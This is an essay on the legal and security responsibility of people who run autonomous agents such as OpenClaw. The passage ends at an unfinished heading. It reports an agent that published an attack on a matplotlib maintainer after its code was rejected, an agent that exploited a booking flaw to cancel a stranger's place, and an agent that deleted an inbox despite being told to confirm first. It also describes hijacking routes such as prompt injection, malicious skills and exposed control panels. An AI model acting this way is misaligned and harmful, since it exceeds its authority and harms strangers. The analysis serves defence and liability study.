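# The Responsibility of Individuals Who Run Autonomous AI Agents on the Public Internet

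## Personal agents and the three ways they cause harm

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as browsing websites, sending messages, paying for things or running code. It is built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produces text in response to text. Since early 2026, private individuals have been running agents on their own computers and with their own passwords, often without watching them. Most of what these agents do affects only the people who set them up, but some of it affects strangers who never agreed to deal with an agent. These strangers may receive its messages, appear in text it publishes or use the same booking system. If one of them is harmed, responsibility has to be decided under law that developed around people acting for themselves or through other people.

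An agent's operator is the person who sets it up, gives it its permissions and keeps it running. Statutes may use the term "user", "deployer" or "keeper" instead. Permissions are the accounts, credentials, tools and money that the agent can use without asking again. The model provider is the company whose language model the agent uses, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude. The agent framework is the program, often open source, that connects the model to accounts and tools.

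The agents in both real cases below ran on the same framework, OpenClaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes it as an open-source tool that runs on the user's own device and works through messaging platforms, so giving it a job feels like texting an assistant. According to Durnas, in *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, announced a move to OpenAI in February 2026, and the project was to become a foundation.

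A language model on its own can only return text. The framework sends the model the operator's request, some standing files (a description of the agent's character, notes on its earlier work) and a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer or text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. The framework carries out that step, sends the result back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the model returns an answer instead. A scheduler can start the cycle at set times, so the agent may act even when nobody has written to it. The most powerful tool is usually the command line, a text interface that can start almost any program on a computer. An agent with a command line needs no special "publish" or "delete" function, because ordinary programs already do those things.

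*Your Agent, Their Asset*, a safety evaluation of OpenClaw, describes an agent with full access to the local machine and links to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. People grant this much access because approving each request takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save. Durnas, who writes for Aikido, a security company with an interest in making agents sound alarming, argues that without broad access OpenClaw is just a chatbot again: "It's only useful when it's dangerous." Andrew Bird, an enthusiast and the operator in the gym case, describes the trade-off in much the same way. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, he wrote that generous permissions had brought both "power" and "blast radius", and that they were still worth granting.

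### Instructed harm, unprompted harm and hijacking

Instructed harm is harm the operator told the agent to do. Someone who has an agent write and send two hundred threatening messages is responsible for them in much the same way as someone who types them.

Unprompted harm is harm the agent causes by its own choice of means, without instruction from the operator or an intruder. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports a mild example. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had been using OpenClaw to send himself a news digest at 5.30 each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts.

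Hijacking happens when an outsider takes control of an agent, either by breaking into its software or by planting instructions in what it reads. The second method is called prompt injection, in which a web page or an email contains text that the agent treats as an instruction.

The law treats these differently mainly because they differ in who, if anyone, intended the harm. In instructed harm, the operator did. In unprompted harm, nobody may have intended it, so a case against the operator has to rest on something the operator did or neglected to do beforehand. In hijacking, the intruder intended the harm, but the victim will probably never find them.

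Real events do not always fit a single category. Operators tend to name a result and leave the means open, and an instruction like "get me into that class" falls somewhere between an order and a wish. An operator can also describe the agent's character in a way that makes some kinds of harm more likely without asking for any of them. If an operator knows what the agent has done and leaves it running, it is harder to blame a repeat on the software alone.

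In common-law countries such as the United States, England and Australia, the law broadly has three main ways of holding an operator to account, and one event can lead to all three. A crime is a wrong against the public. The state prosecutes it and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious offences, the state must also prove a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. A conviction can mean a fine, a criminal record or prison. A tort is a civil wrong against a particular person, who brings the claim and needs to show only that it is more likely true than not. Many torts require no intent. In negligence, the most common tort, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the loss. A successful claimant usually gets money and occasionally an order that the defendant stop. A breach of contract is a broken promise, and as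 a rule only a party to the agreement can sue. That party must prove the agreement and the breach but usually not any fault, and can recover compensation or end the agreement, which for an online service often means closing the account. An operator seldom has a contract with the strangers their agent harms, but often has one with the websites and services the agent used to reach them.

### The matplotlib case

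Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him as saying that Matplotlib is downloaded about 130 million times a month and describing a surge of poor contributions written with AI tools. The project had responded by requiring that a human who understands the code stand behind every new submission.

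In the second week of February 2026, an OpenClaw agent with the GitHub account name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib. It was responding to a request that, as Willison noted, the maintainers had labelled a good first task for newcomers. The change replaced one array operation with a faster one in three places, and the agent measured a drop from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. Shambaugh closed the submission, saying the task was "intended for human contributors".

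The agent described what it did next in Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log on its public website. Using GitHub's command-line tool, it looked up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions and found at least seven accepted speed improvements, including one of 25%. It then wrote a post that called it hypocritical to reject the agent's own 36% improvement after accepting these, and attributed the rejection to ego and insecurity. It published the post on its website and left a link under the closed submission, where Shambaugh and the other maintainers would see it. The log describes these steps under the heading "Counterattack" and includes "Research is weaponizable" in its closing list of lessons.

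Shambaugh investigated and described what happened in several posts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The attack was about 1,100 words long. GitHub activity data showed the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period, and the agent kept working for the remaining 51 hours. It published an apology during the same period, but the attack stayed online.

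Some days later, the operator came forward anonymously in a statement published on The Shamblog. It described a "social experiment" in which an agent would find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so, as Shambaugh observes, no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator had told the agent to schedule its own work and to blog often, so that the operator could read about its progress instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its submissions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

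The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (The operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", almost certainly leaving out a "not".) When the agent passed on the angry reaction, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator gave no reason for this in the statement. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive.

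The operator also released the agent's personality file, which OpenClaw calls SOUL.md. It differed from the framework's default version. It opened with "Your a scientific programming God!" and instructed the agent to have strong opinions, to "call things out", to champion free speech and, if right, not to stand down or let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The text under a heading about the only real rule was "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." A fair reader would take the first sentence to prohibit the attack, but the last permitted almost everything else. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the document is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get a model past its safety training.

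It is also unclear who wrote the file. It ends with an invitation for the agent to revise it as it learns, and the operator could not say when the lines on free speech and on not standing down were added. Shambaugh thinks the spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote some parts, and the smooth phrasing suggests that the model wrote others.

Shambaugh put numbers on three explanations:

- **The agent acted without direction: 75%.** The round-the-clock activity fits this, as does the speed of the research and writing, which Shambaugh judged too fast for a person. The posts read like machine prose, while the operator's statement is misspelt and wanders. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll.
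- **The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved: 20%.** The operator is anonymous, the statement may be invented, and no records exist beyond what the agent did on GitHub. The operator could have sent it a message at any point in the 59 hours. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists.
- **A human posed as an AI: 5%.** Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that people pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

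The activity data is the best evidence here. It shows that software was doing the work, but it can't rule out a private instruction from the operator, such as "hit back at him". The case for unprompted harm therefore depends more on the operator's own word than one might infer from the 75% figure. A similar episode the next month lends the case a little support. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports on an agent named Tom that published complaints on its blog after Wikipedia's editors had shut it out. Gizmodo was more sceptical about MJ Rathbun and saw a careless individual behind an agent set up to churn out hyperbolic posts. That is closer to Shambaugh's view than it sounds, since the 75% includes the possibility that the operator wrote a combative file and stopped paying attention.

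### The Australian gym case

Andrew Bird, of Melbourne, is head of AI at the technology company Affinda. He ran OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and talked to it through WhatsApp. Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, says that Bird had already used it for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings. The events took place in April 2026 and became widely known when Australia's ABC News reported them on 10 August.

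Bird first asked the agent to book him into a popular morning class. The agent reported that it had found a way to reserve classes far beyond the gym's normal booking window. Accounts differ on whether it made such bookings or only offered to. Bird therefore knew that the agent had found a way around one of the gym's rules when he made his next request. He was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week and, in the ABC wording quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), asked "if it was possible to move him to the top". Taken literally, that is a question about what could be done. The agent replied that the system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, that it had tried this on the person in first position, and that the cancellation had gone through. This moved Bird from fourth to third.

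Bird asked the agent to put the person back, and it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back," according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Men's Fitness reports that the booking software checked whether a user had the right to create a reservation or join a waitlist, but apparently ran no such check on cancellations. The agent could therefore remove a stranger but not add one. The person could only have rejoined at the back of the queue. Bird then had the agent draft an email warning the software company about the flaw, and approved it before it was sent.

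The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, issued a notice the day after the ABC report. ASD (2026) said that the user "didn't explicitly approve" the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. It advised individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks and avoid giving them broad access. *Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists Bird among the deployers and Anthropic and Steinberger among the developers. The register's editors assigned these labels, which carry no legal weight.

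The account is open to doubt. It comes from one person, whose employer sells AI products to businesses, as readers pointed out. Bird's blog post from the spring says only that the agent "could" cancel other members' reservations, not that it had. Bird later deleted the post without explanation and declined to speak to the BBC. Reports differ on whether the agent booked weeks or months ahead. The ABC named neither the gym nor the software company, the company would not discuss security matters, and nobody has identified the member who lost the place.

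A test by Aikido makes the story more plausible but doesn't confirm it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the firm built an imitation booking site with both of the reported weaknesses and ran the same model on it through an April version of OpenClaw. The agent got round the booking window in nine of ten runs, five of them after the first message, and cancelled another user's reservation in two. Nobody had told it to exploit anything. Because Aikido planted the flaws itself, the test doesn't show whether the Melbourne gym's software had them. The researchers also ran the model without its extended reasoning, which they thought would have produced more refusals. Even so, two cancellations in ten runs suggest that an operator should have expected the agent to do this sometimes, though not every time. Steinberger told Information Age that the newest models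 from the leading companies usually reject this kind of behaviour.

If the account is accurate, the only loss was a place on a waitlist. The case matters because the same exchange could have been about a hospital appointment.

### An invented case of hijacking

The third case is fictional. A hobbyist runs an agent on a spare laptop at home. It can use her email account, a messaging account, a prepaid card with $200 on it and the command line. She uses it to sort her mail and watch prices. She installed it in January by following the project's instructions, left most settings unchanged, and has not updated it since.

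One Friday evening in June, an outsider takes control of the agent. The outsider may have exploited a flaw in the framework that a later update had fixed, or planted text in an email that the agent read. The woman who runs the agent cannot tell afterwards which it was.

Over the weekend the agent sends 3,000 messages from her accounts to strangers, posing as a parcel company and asking for a small delivery fee. Forty people pay, and one of them also hands over his bank details and loses $4,000. Meanwhile the laptop and several thousand other machines flood a small online shop's website with requests, and the shop is unreachable for all of Saturday, its busiest day.

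On Saturday afternoon her internet provider emails her a warning about unusual traffic from her connection. She reads it on Monday morning and switches the laptop off. She did not order any of this or profit from it. The police never identify the intruder. The victims have only her name, because the messages came from her accounts and some of the traffic came from her home connection.

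## How an agent is taken over, and what its operator can prevent

The hobbyist in the invented case never finds out how the intruder got in. An intruder can take over an agent in five main ways: through an open control panel, a flaw in the framework, a malicious add-on, stolen credentials or prompt injection. She could have closed some of these routes herself in a few minutes. Closing the others depends on the framework's developers or the model provider, so she could only have limited the damage from those.

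### Open control panels

OpenClaw runs a background program, the gateway, that passes messages between the model, the chat apps and the tools. Its owner manages it through a control panel in a web browser. On a normal installation, only programs on the same computer can reach the panel. The panel becomes reachable from the public internet when an operator changes that setting, perhaps to use the agent while travelling, or sets OpenClaw up carelessly on a rented cloud machine. Operators also commonly isolate an agent in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. But according to OpenClaw's *Security* page, the project's container images listen on an exposed address by default, so an operator who uses one as a precaution can open the panel to strangers.

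Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests systems by breaking into them, as warning that a badly configured panel gives an intruder every credential the agent uses and months of private messages. The intruder can also write to the operator's contacts in the operator's name, and can filter or rewrite what the agent shows the operator, who may therefore not notice the intrusion.

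Estimates of how many panels are exposed vary widely. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 on 31 January 2026 by searching the internet for the panel's page title, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations in early February. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) put the figure at more than 135,000 by 12 February. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) queried Censys's data for 31 March and found 63,070 live installations.

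CyberDesserts interprets this as a 53% fall in six weeks, after a lot of bad publicity. That may be right, but the comparison uses two companies' scanners, and Censys's figures tripled between January and March, though its searches differed somewhat. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a figure of about 500,000 for late March, eight times the Censys number. The Censys count is easier to trust because CyberDesserts published the query.

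Most of the exposed panels Censys found in January still required a token, which works like a password. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, an alert from the University of Hong Kong, put the number with no authentication at more than 900. About half of the March installations ran on machines rented from three Chinese cloud companies. A laptop at home usually sits behind a router that blocks uninvited connections, so these counts are weak evidence about people like the hobbyist.

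Keeping the panel private takes no extra work on a normal installation, and OpenClaw has a built-in command that checks for an exposed panel and other common mistakes. Reaching the agent safely from elsewhere takes more skill, because the operator has to set up an encrypted connection.

### Flaws in the framework

A private address does not stop every intruder. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a flaw disclosed on 1 February that let an attacker run code on an operator's computer after one click on a malicious link. An attacker who can run code there can read the agent's files and use its accounts, usually without visible signs.

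*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), by Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, counts more than 400 flaws recorded in OpenClaw by late April. Over 100 were rated high severity, and more than ten were critical, meaning that a stranger could easily take full control remotely. The count is high partly because OpenClaw began as a hobby project with little security testing, and probably also because its fame led researchers to examine it more closely.

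The developers have released fixes quickly. IMDA counted over 100 updates between the first release in November 2025 and 27 April 2026, or about four a week. Operators have been slower to install them. Of the 40,214 installations that SecurityScorecard found in early February, 12,812 were open to complete takeover through a flaw that already had a fix. The hobbyist, who installed OpenClaw in January and never updated it, would have missed every fix released after that and before June.

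The software has improved since then. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises OpenClaw's own announcement, reports that the developers fixed everything that needed action. One of the fixed versions is a long-term support release, which makes updating easier because such releases normally bring fixes without new features.

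Even a careful operator is exposed to flaws that have no fix yet. In May, IMDA mentioned NVIDIA's NemoClaw as a tool for running OpenClaw more securely. In August, *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) reported that a website could exploit NemoClaw's network settings to plant lasting instructions in an agent, invisible to the user. NVIDIA had released fixes for macOS and Linux but not for Windows, according to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), so Windows users were still vulnerable even if they kept NemoClaw up to date.

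### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw's add-ons are called skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent follows using its own privileges, as *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains. A malicious skill may contain a script that steals files, or just a sentence telling the agent to send them somewhere. Most skills come from public catalogues such as ClawHub. In early 2026, publishing on ClawHub required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

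Koi Security, a security company, found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. By 5 February, another team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. These skills stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites an estimate that about 20% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious. It also cites a study of 98,380 skills from public registries, which confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious.

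Much of that gap comes from how people count. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 cases by hand, counted republished copies separately, and left many flagged skills unchecked for lack of time. A few attackers can produce an alarming percentage by uploading hundreds of copies. A malicious skill's rank in the listings probably matters more to an operator than the total number of malicious skills. Attackers inflated download counts and ratings to raise their skills' rank, and MITRE describes a researcher's test in which a poisoned skill passed 4,000 downloads within an hour.

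The operator is unlikely to notice the theft, because it happens while the agent is doing something useful. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which examined 703 malicious skills found in circulation, describes how reading a password can look like setting up a login. One skill made the agent fetch the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the operator never used that skill again. Deleting a malicious skill may therefore not be enough, and IMDA advises rebuilding the agent from a clean copy.

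An operator can avoid this route by installing no skills, but the agent then lacks the functions they add. Choosing a few from known publishers is a reasonable compromise. IMDA also suggests inspecting the code, which most hobbyists can't do. ClawHub now shows the results of security scans, but *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that criminals were still distributing malicious skills in June.

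### Stolen credentials

A password or access key works for anyone who has it. An agent keeps many of them in one place, often without encryption. Claw Times reports that a criminal offered to sell access to a chief executive's computer while the executive was still chatting with the OpenClaw agent on it. The agent stored its files in plain text. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, added a special store for secrets but did not encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

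An intruder who has copied an agent's credentials can keep using them after the agent is shut down. When the hobbyist switched off her laptop on Monday, she stopped the traffic from her connection, but the intruder could still have sent messages from her email account. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* guide therefore tells operators to stop the gateway and then replace its token, the messaging credentials and the keys to the model. This is tedious, and an operator has to remember every service the agent could use.

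Separate accounts reduce the loss, as do credentials that permit only certain actions or expire quickly. How much these measures limit the agent's usefulness depends on its task. A separate email account is little use to someone who wants her own mail sorted, but she could let the agent read and label messages without sending them, if her email service allows it. For stronger protection, IMDA also recommends giving the agent only placeholders and having another program insert the real credentials, though few hobbyists could set that up.

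### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in something the operator wants the agent to read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, an agent checks a user's email, and text in a marketing message tells it to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no hint of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

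The researchers treat these rates as an upper bound, because contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know much less. But the rates are per attempt, and successes rose roughly in line with attempts. At 0.5%, 200 attempts would produce about one success on average, and an attacker can easily send 200 emails.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own browser software, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

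These results may not apply to an agent on OpenClaw. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with the company's improved safeguards. An operator using another framework can't assume that it has the same safeguards. Providers are also hard to compare. VentureBeat compared documents from the spring and found that OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, while Google gave no figures for prompt injection.

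Attackers may not need hidden text. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested live agents by having people other than the owner ask them to run commands, transfer data and fetch private emails. The agents refused only requests that looked openly suspicious. They complied with most and disclosed 124 email records. One agent declined to arrange a meeting but gave away the other person's private email address in its refusal. This was in February, and newer models might refuse more. OpenClaw now answers most unknown senders with a pairing code, which the owner must approve before the agent will deal with them. That blocks strangers' direct messages, but not text in the web pages and emails the agent reads.

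OpenClaw's developers do not promise to fix prompt injection. In OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, they say they close reports of it without action unless the attack also gets past another control. They tell operators to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit what a manipulated agent can do. In OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* guide, they also recommend the newest and strongest model for any agent with tools. As an example of the cost, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $40 per million written. At that price, an agent that read a million tokens and wrote 50,000 each day would cost $10 a day.

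A strong model is less help against an intruder in the control panel, because the intruder gives orders as if they were the operator and the model would have to refuse those orders. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company tested.

### Limiting the damage

Requiring the operator's approval before irreversible actions is probably the most useful of the precautions that work however an intruder gets in. It would also have helped in the two real cases, where nobody had hijacked the agent. Bird could have declined the cancellation, and MJ Rathbun's operator would at least have had to see the post before it went out. IMDA suggests requiring consent for payments, deletions and similar steps, and leaving low-risk tasks automatic.

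The software has to enforce any rule that the agent get approval before acting. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting her inbox anyway. Krebs on Security quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. An operator therefore needs a way to stop the agent remotely. The approval rule and the stop control should both be kept where the agent can't change them, since an intruder with command-line access could otherwise switch them off.

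Without logs or session transcripts, an operator may be unable to show afterwards that there was an intruder. By default, OpenClaw keeps its main log in a temporary folder, which IMDA warns is cleared whenever the computer restarts. An operator can change the location in minutes. The transcripts are stored elsewhere and would normally survive a restart, although an intruder could delete them too.

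Several popular precautions protect the operator much more than anyone else. The prepaid card limited the hobbyist's loss to $200 but did nothing for the man who lost $4,000. MJ Rathbun's isolated machine kept the operator's data safe while the agent attacked Shambaugh. Limits on outgoing traffic protect strangers more. IMDA recommends sending all of this traffic through a separate program that restricts which services the agent can contact and how often. Such a program could have stopped most of the 3,000 messages and the flood of requests to the shop, but setting one up takes networking skills that many hobbyists lack.

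### What only the makers can fix

An operator decides who can reach the panel, how soon to update, which skills to install and what permissions to grant. Only the framework's developers can write the fixes and encrypt the stored secrets. The people who run the skill catalogues have to keep criminals out of them, and the model's provider is responsible for making the model harder to deceive.

An operator can change an agent's default settings but first has to know that they exist. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the operator's computer without asking for approval, which its developers call "intentional UX", a deliberate choice for the user's convenience. Its sandbox, an isolated area for running risky commands, is also off by default. CertiK, a security company, compares running such an agent to managing a privileged employee and advises non-technical people to wait for safer versions.

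How much the hobbyist could have prevented depends on how her agent was taken over. If the intruder used an old software flaw, an update would have kept them out. If the agent obeyed a malicious email, she could not have guaranteed that it would ignore the text, but requiring approvals or limiting the messages it could send could have prevented most of the harm.

| Route | Precaution | Cost to the operator | Remaining risk |
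|---|---|---|---|
| Open control panel | Private address, strong token, built-in security check | Almost none on a normal installation; safe remote access takes some skill | Flaws that let a website reach programs on a private address |
| Flaw in the framework | Prompt updates | A few minutes each time, and a working setup may break | Flaws that the developers have not yet found or fixed |
| Malicious add-on | No add-ons, or a few from known publishers | Lost functions; checking code takes expertise | Bad add-ons that look reputable; code that survives removal |
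| Stolen credentials | Separate accounts, narrow credentials, spending limits, quick replacement after a theft | Setup time; the agent can do less with the operator's own accounts | Misuse before the operator notices; unencrypted secrets on the disk |
| Prompt injection | Strong model, approved senders, enforced approval, limits on outgoing messages | Higher model bills, interruptions and some technical work | The model may still obey hostile text and misuse whatever it can do without approval |

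## Whose act it is: the operator, the makers or nobody

The precautions an operator took or skipped matter in court only if the operator is legally responsible for what the agent did. Lawyers call this the question of attribution. Software is not a legal person, but that doesn't prove the usual conclusion that a human must be responsible.

### From "not a person" to "a human must answer"

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties, which includes companies as well as human beings. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

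1. Only a legal person can be liable for harm.
2. An AI agent is not a legal person.
3. So the agent is not liable for the harm it does.
4. Somebody must be liable for that harm.
5. That somebody is the operator.

The second step describes the law as it stands. No AI system has legal personhood yet, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and *Operational Agency* (2026) says current law treats AI as mere property. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the debate, includes a proposal for limited personhood, under which agents could make contracts and answer for their own conduct. Unless such an agent also held money or insurance, its victims couldn't collect the damages they were awarded. The review also covers a challenge to the first step from Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who would give agents legal duties without making them legal persons, and would have developers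 build them to refuse illegal orders. That might prevent some harm, but it leaves open whom a victim could sue.

The fourth step is the weak one, because the law does not require somebody to pay for every harm. If nobody was at fault and no contract covers the loss, the victim usually bears it, or in the words of Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the loss "lies where it falls". A claimant needs a ground for making a particular person pay, such as intent, carelessness, a broken promise or a rule of strict liability.

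At the fifth step, the candidates in the gym case include Bird, OpenClaw's developers, Anthropic and the company that made the booking software. More than one of them could be liable for the same loss.

Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as proof that people answer for their AI, but the ruling depended on the airline's relationship with its customer. In 2022, a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "remarkable" and rejected it. To hold the airline liable, it also had to find that the airline owed its customer reasonable care over what its website told him and had not taken it. A stranger who receives a message from a hobbyist's agent has no such relationship with the hobbyist.

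### Tool, employee, contractor or legal agent

Lawyers have tried to fit AI agents into four existing categories, and the choice of category matters a lot to an operator who set a goal without specifying how to reach it. Bird's question about the waitlist is a good test.

If the agent is a tool, Bird is responsible only for his own conduct. He isn't liable simply because a cancellation happened, but he may be if a careful person would not have put that question to software that had already found a way around one of the gym's rules. The agent fits this category awkwardly because, unlike an ordinary tool, it chooses how to do a task. Any fault of Bird's therefore lies earlier than the harm, in how he set up, instructed and supervised the agent.

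If the agent is like an employee, Bird is in a much worse position. Under vicarious liability, employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of the job, even if the employers were not at fault. The agent used a bad method, but it was doing the job Bird gave it, so Bird would have to pay for any wrong it committed, however carefully he had set it up.

Treating the agent as an independent contractor gives nearly the opposite result. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that American courts distinguish employees from contractors by whether the hirer controls how the work is done. Someone who specifies only the result has hired a contractor and generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Bird specified only a result, so he probably wouldn't be liable. Under this rule, the less operators supervise their agents, the less liability they face, which seems perverse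 for software. The rule is tolerable between humans largely because the victim can sue the contractor, which isn't possible when the contractor is software.

The last category is the agent in the older legal sense, a person who agrees to act for someone else (the principal) and under the principal's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) gives an example of how much an open instruction can authorize. A boss tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although another carrier would have charged $75. The assistant probably had authority, because a reasonable person in that position would have believed that the boss consented. By the same test, a human assistant could hardly have believed that Bird consented to cancelling a stranger's place,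 and most would have asked first. But authority mainly determines whether a contract binds the principal, and it has less bearing on who compensates a stranger.

Another, more basic objection to the fourth category is that legal agency requires both sides to consent, and software can't. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law, and uses agency law only to analyse the problems they raise. A few scholars disagree. Anat Lior, for example, wants legislatures to amend agency law to recognise computer programs.

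The tool model fits existing law best. The employee and contractor models both assume a second person who could have committed the wrong, and they lead to opposite conclusions on the same facts.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The most detailed official treatment of the employee model is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. The Taskforce is a group of legal experts that explains how English law applies to new technology. The Ministry of Justice supports it, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs it. It published the statement on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

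The statement runs to 130 pages and covers harm that nobody set out to cause. Whittaker, a lawyer who sat on the expert group behind it, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement leaves out data protection and the formation of contracts by AI. It is not law, so no judge has to follow it. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. They will probably take this one seriously too, though courts in Australia or the United States have less reason to.

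The Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Vicarious liability passes one person's liability on to another. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a pedestrian, the driver is liable, and so the employer is too. An AI, however capable it becomes, is not a legal person and can't be liable for anything, so it has no liability to pass on.

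The Taskforce was describing existing law, but there is a reasonable argument for changing it. Courts arguably developed vicarious liability for practical reasons, since an employer profits from the work, can supervise it and can insure against its risks. Some of that is also true of an operator.

An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses AI. A person may also owe a non-delegable duty, which they can't discharge by handing the work to someone or something else. An English hospital trust that owes such a duty to a patient would be responsible for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it had chosen the tool carefully. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) points out that these duties are rare and gives prisons, care homes and schools as examples of where they arise. A hobbyist will hardly ever owe one to a stranger.

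Operators can still be liable even if vicarious liability is rejected. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce as finding it "highly likely that a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Whittaker and Slaughter and May both report this point as part of the Taskforce's discussion of causation. It is therefore better read as meaning that an agent's independence doesn't break the link between someone's carelessness and the harm, and that the claimant still has to prove the carelessness. The words "and/or" leave open whether the developer, the deployer or both would have to pay.

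The Taskforce was more lenient about hijacking. It thought a developer or deployer was unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The second exception could apply to the hobbyist, because she never installed the updates and read the warning too late.

### California's bar on the autonomy defence

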